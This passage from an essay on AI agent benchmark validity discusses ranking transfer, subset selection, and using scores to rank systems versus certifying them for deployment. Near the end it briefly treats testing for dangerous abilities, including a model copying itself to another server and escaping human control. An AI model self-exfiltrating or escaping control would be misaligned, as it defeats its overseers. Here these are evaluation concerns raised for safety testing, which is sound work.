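| Execution | 13 | 5 | 54.6 | 53.2 | −0.13 |

The execution result rests on very little data. Each scenario counts for about nine points, so the public leader's fall from 72.73% to 45.45% means it passed five scenarios, not eight. If a team has a 55% chance of passing each of 11 independent scenarios, luck alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 15 points, so teams of similar ability could easily change places. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, which excludes a strong positive relationship but not a moderate one, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* calls the result "suggestive only". Choosing each team's best public entry also favours lucky entries, which may help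 explain why planning scores fell on the hidden scenarios.

The competition also compared teams' code around a single model. Its results are therefore evidence about whether a small public test can pick the best agent framework, but weak evidence about whether GPT and Claude models would keep their ranking on a different task. The 0.69 for planning suggests that rankings transfer fairly well, although by the position paper's strict standard anything below 0.85 is evidence of poor transfer. The paper cites a more relevant comparison, Exgentic, in which rankings of agents on six quite different benchmarks correlated at between 0.32 and 0.85.

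*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes three ways to test rankings properly. Researchers could hold back some of a benchmark's tasks, rank agents on five of AssetOpsBench's six groups of tasks and test them on the sixth, or reword the tasks, for instance by renaming "Chiller 6" as "Unit-CHX-06". They would then rank agents by a new score:

PV = α × average score − β × spread of its ranks in new settings − γ × spread of its scores across tasks

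The paper leaves the weights α, β and γ for later work. The last term needs more thought because it uses the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of scores. On tasks with one pass-or-fail attempt each, this range is 0 for an agent that passes 20% and 1 for an agent that passes 70%, so the formula would penalise the better agent. All three tests are also limited to AssetOpsBench. Nobody has yet compared its rankings with results in real plants, such as how often operators overrule an agent.

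Ndzomga's results show that a smaller sample of a benchmark can stand in for the whole when ranking agents, but not that the benchmark can stand in for other work. Across eight agent benchmarks, a subset of tasks predicted agents' ranking on the full set, which includes that subset, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 at best, even for agent frameworks not used to choose the subset. Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable. The method keeps only tasks that earlier agents passed in 30% to 70% of attempts, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. This filter could even widen the gap between what a benchmark is named for and what it tests. If it were applied separately to ELT-Bench's two stages, it would remove nearly all the loading work, because current agents almost always complete it, and the ranking would hardly change.

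The objection is therefore partly right. A narrow suite can probably tell a much stronger model from a much weaker one, even on work the suite doesn't test. But it doesn't reliably rank agents with similar scores, and their order may change when the untested work needs different knowledge. On DataClawEval, for example, the overall leader lost to a cheaper model on data streams.

### How the use of a score changes the evidence it needs

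In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo attributes much of the argument over benchmarks to people using the same score for different purposes. Researchers defend the score as a compass, which only has to point towards better systems, while critics attack it as a certificate that a system is ready to use. A benchmark may rank systems correctly without reliably showing how capable each one is, and doing either doesn't show that it measures the ability it is named for.

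An invented example shows how a gap in coverage affects order and level differently. Suppose that a suite covers 70% of a job and leaves out the other 30%. Agent A passes 70% of the tasks and Agent B passes 60%. On the whole job, A has earned 49 points (0.7 × 70) and B has earned 42. To overtake A, B would have to do more than 23 points better on the missing work (7 ÷ 0.3). That could happen, but A is the reasonable choice for someone with no other information. In general, if A leads by L points on the tested work and the suite leaves out a share g of the job, B has to lead on the missing work by more than:

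L × (1 − g) ÷ g

When the suite leaves out only a tenth of the job, B would need a lead of over 90 points.

Suppose a company will use A only if it can do 75% of the job. A might be able to do anywhere from 49% to 79% of it, so the company can't decide, even though the same gap probably didn't change the ranking. Adding more tasks of the existing kinds wouldn't help. The company has to test A on the missing work or give that work to someone else.

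For deployment, the score must also reflect how much harm mistakes cause. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call this consequential validity and illustrate it with WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts. GraphCast, a machine-learning model, beat a leading conventional forecasting system on several of the benchmark's main measures. But such models often blur their longer-range forecasts to hedge against uncertainty, and the usual measures penalise errors about rare, severe events too lightly. An emergency service could therefore choose the top-ranked model and get worse storm warnings. Agent benchmarks can have the same problem, since deleting a customer database and formatting a date badly may each count as one failed task.

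Koyejo adds that the errors harm different people. A developer that follows a misleading benchmark usually wastes its own time and computing power, but a company that deploys an agent before it is ready often harms customers who had no say in the testing.

It is even harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. For a ranking or a deployment decision, good results on most of the work can partly make up for a gap. But if a model could copy itself to another server in ten ways and a suite tests nine, failing at all nine doesn't make the tenth 90% safe. Even for the ways tested, zero successes in 100 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

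The cases also differ in which direction of error is worse. A company choosing a customer service agent should worry most about scores that are too high, such as those inflated by τ-bench's refusal tasks. In tests of dangerous abilities, the worst error is a score that is too low. An agent that fails a hacking test because of a misplaced password or a badly written framework looks safe, but someone else may fix the problem in an afternoon. Testers of dangerous abilities should therefore audit failures first and check that the agent could at least operate the tools.

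Because abilities tend to rise together, a high general score is a reason to suspect a dangerous ability that nobody has tested. Using WMDP, Ren and colleagues found that generally stronger models had more knowledge that could help with weapons and cyberattacks.

### Narrowing the claim instead of widening the suite

Raji and colleagues' objection would still apply if any particular gap were filled. If no finite set of tasks can cover an ability as broad as software engineering, adding tasks will never justify naming a benchmark after that ability, and a better coverage map will only show more precisely what the benchmark misses.

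Freiesleben and Zezulka's solution is to change the claim. They treat the interpretation of a benchmark as an argument with a measurement, some assumptions and a conclusion. The researcher states the conclusion, works out which assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against them, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For ImageNet, they reject the claim that a model's error rate shows how often it would misclassify images in general, but keep the claim that a better rank indicates progress in image classification, because models have ranked similarly on other datasets.

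The same approach works for agents. The claim that an agent can do data engineering requires assumptions about scraping, upkeep and much else that ELT-Bench gives no reason to accept. The claim that it can usually set up a first load through standard connectors requires far fewer, and it isn't empty, because anyone can test it by writing new tasks of that kind. A developer could always claim only that the agent passed these 96 tasks, which is safe but useless to anyone with a different task.

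Narrowing a claim fails if the change appears only in the details, as in the kRAIG paper, whose abstract still claims a gain in extraction. Narrowing also can't help when the decision is broad. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it could escape human control, and knowing only that it didn't do so by nine particular routes isn't enough to decide.
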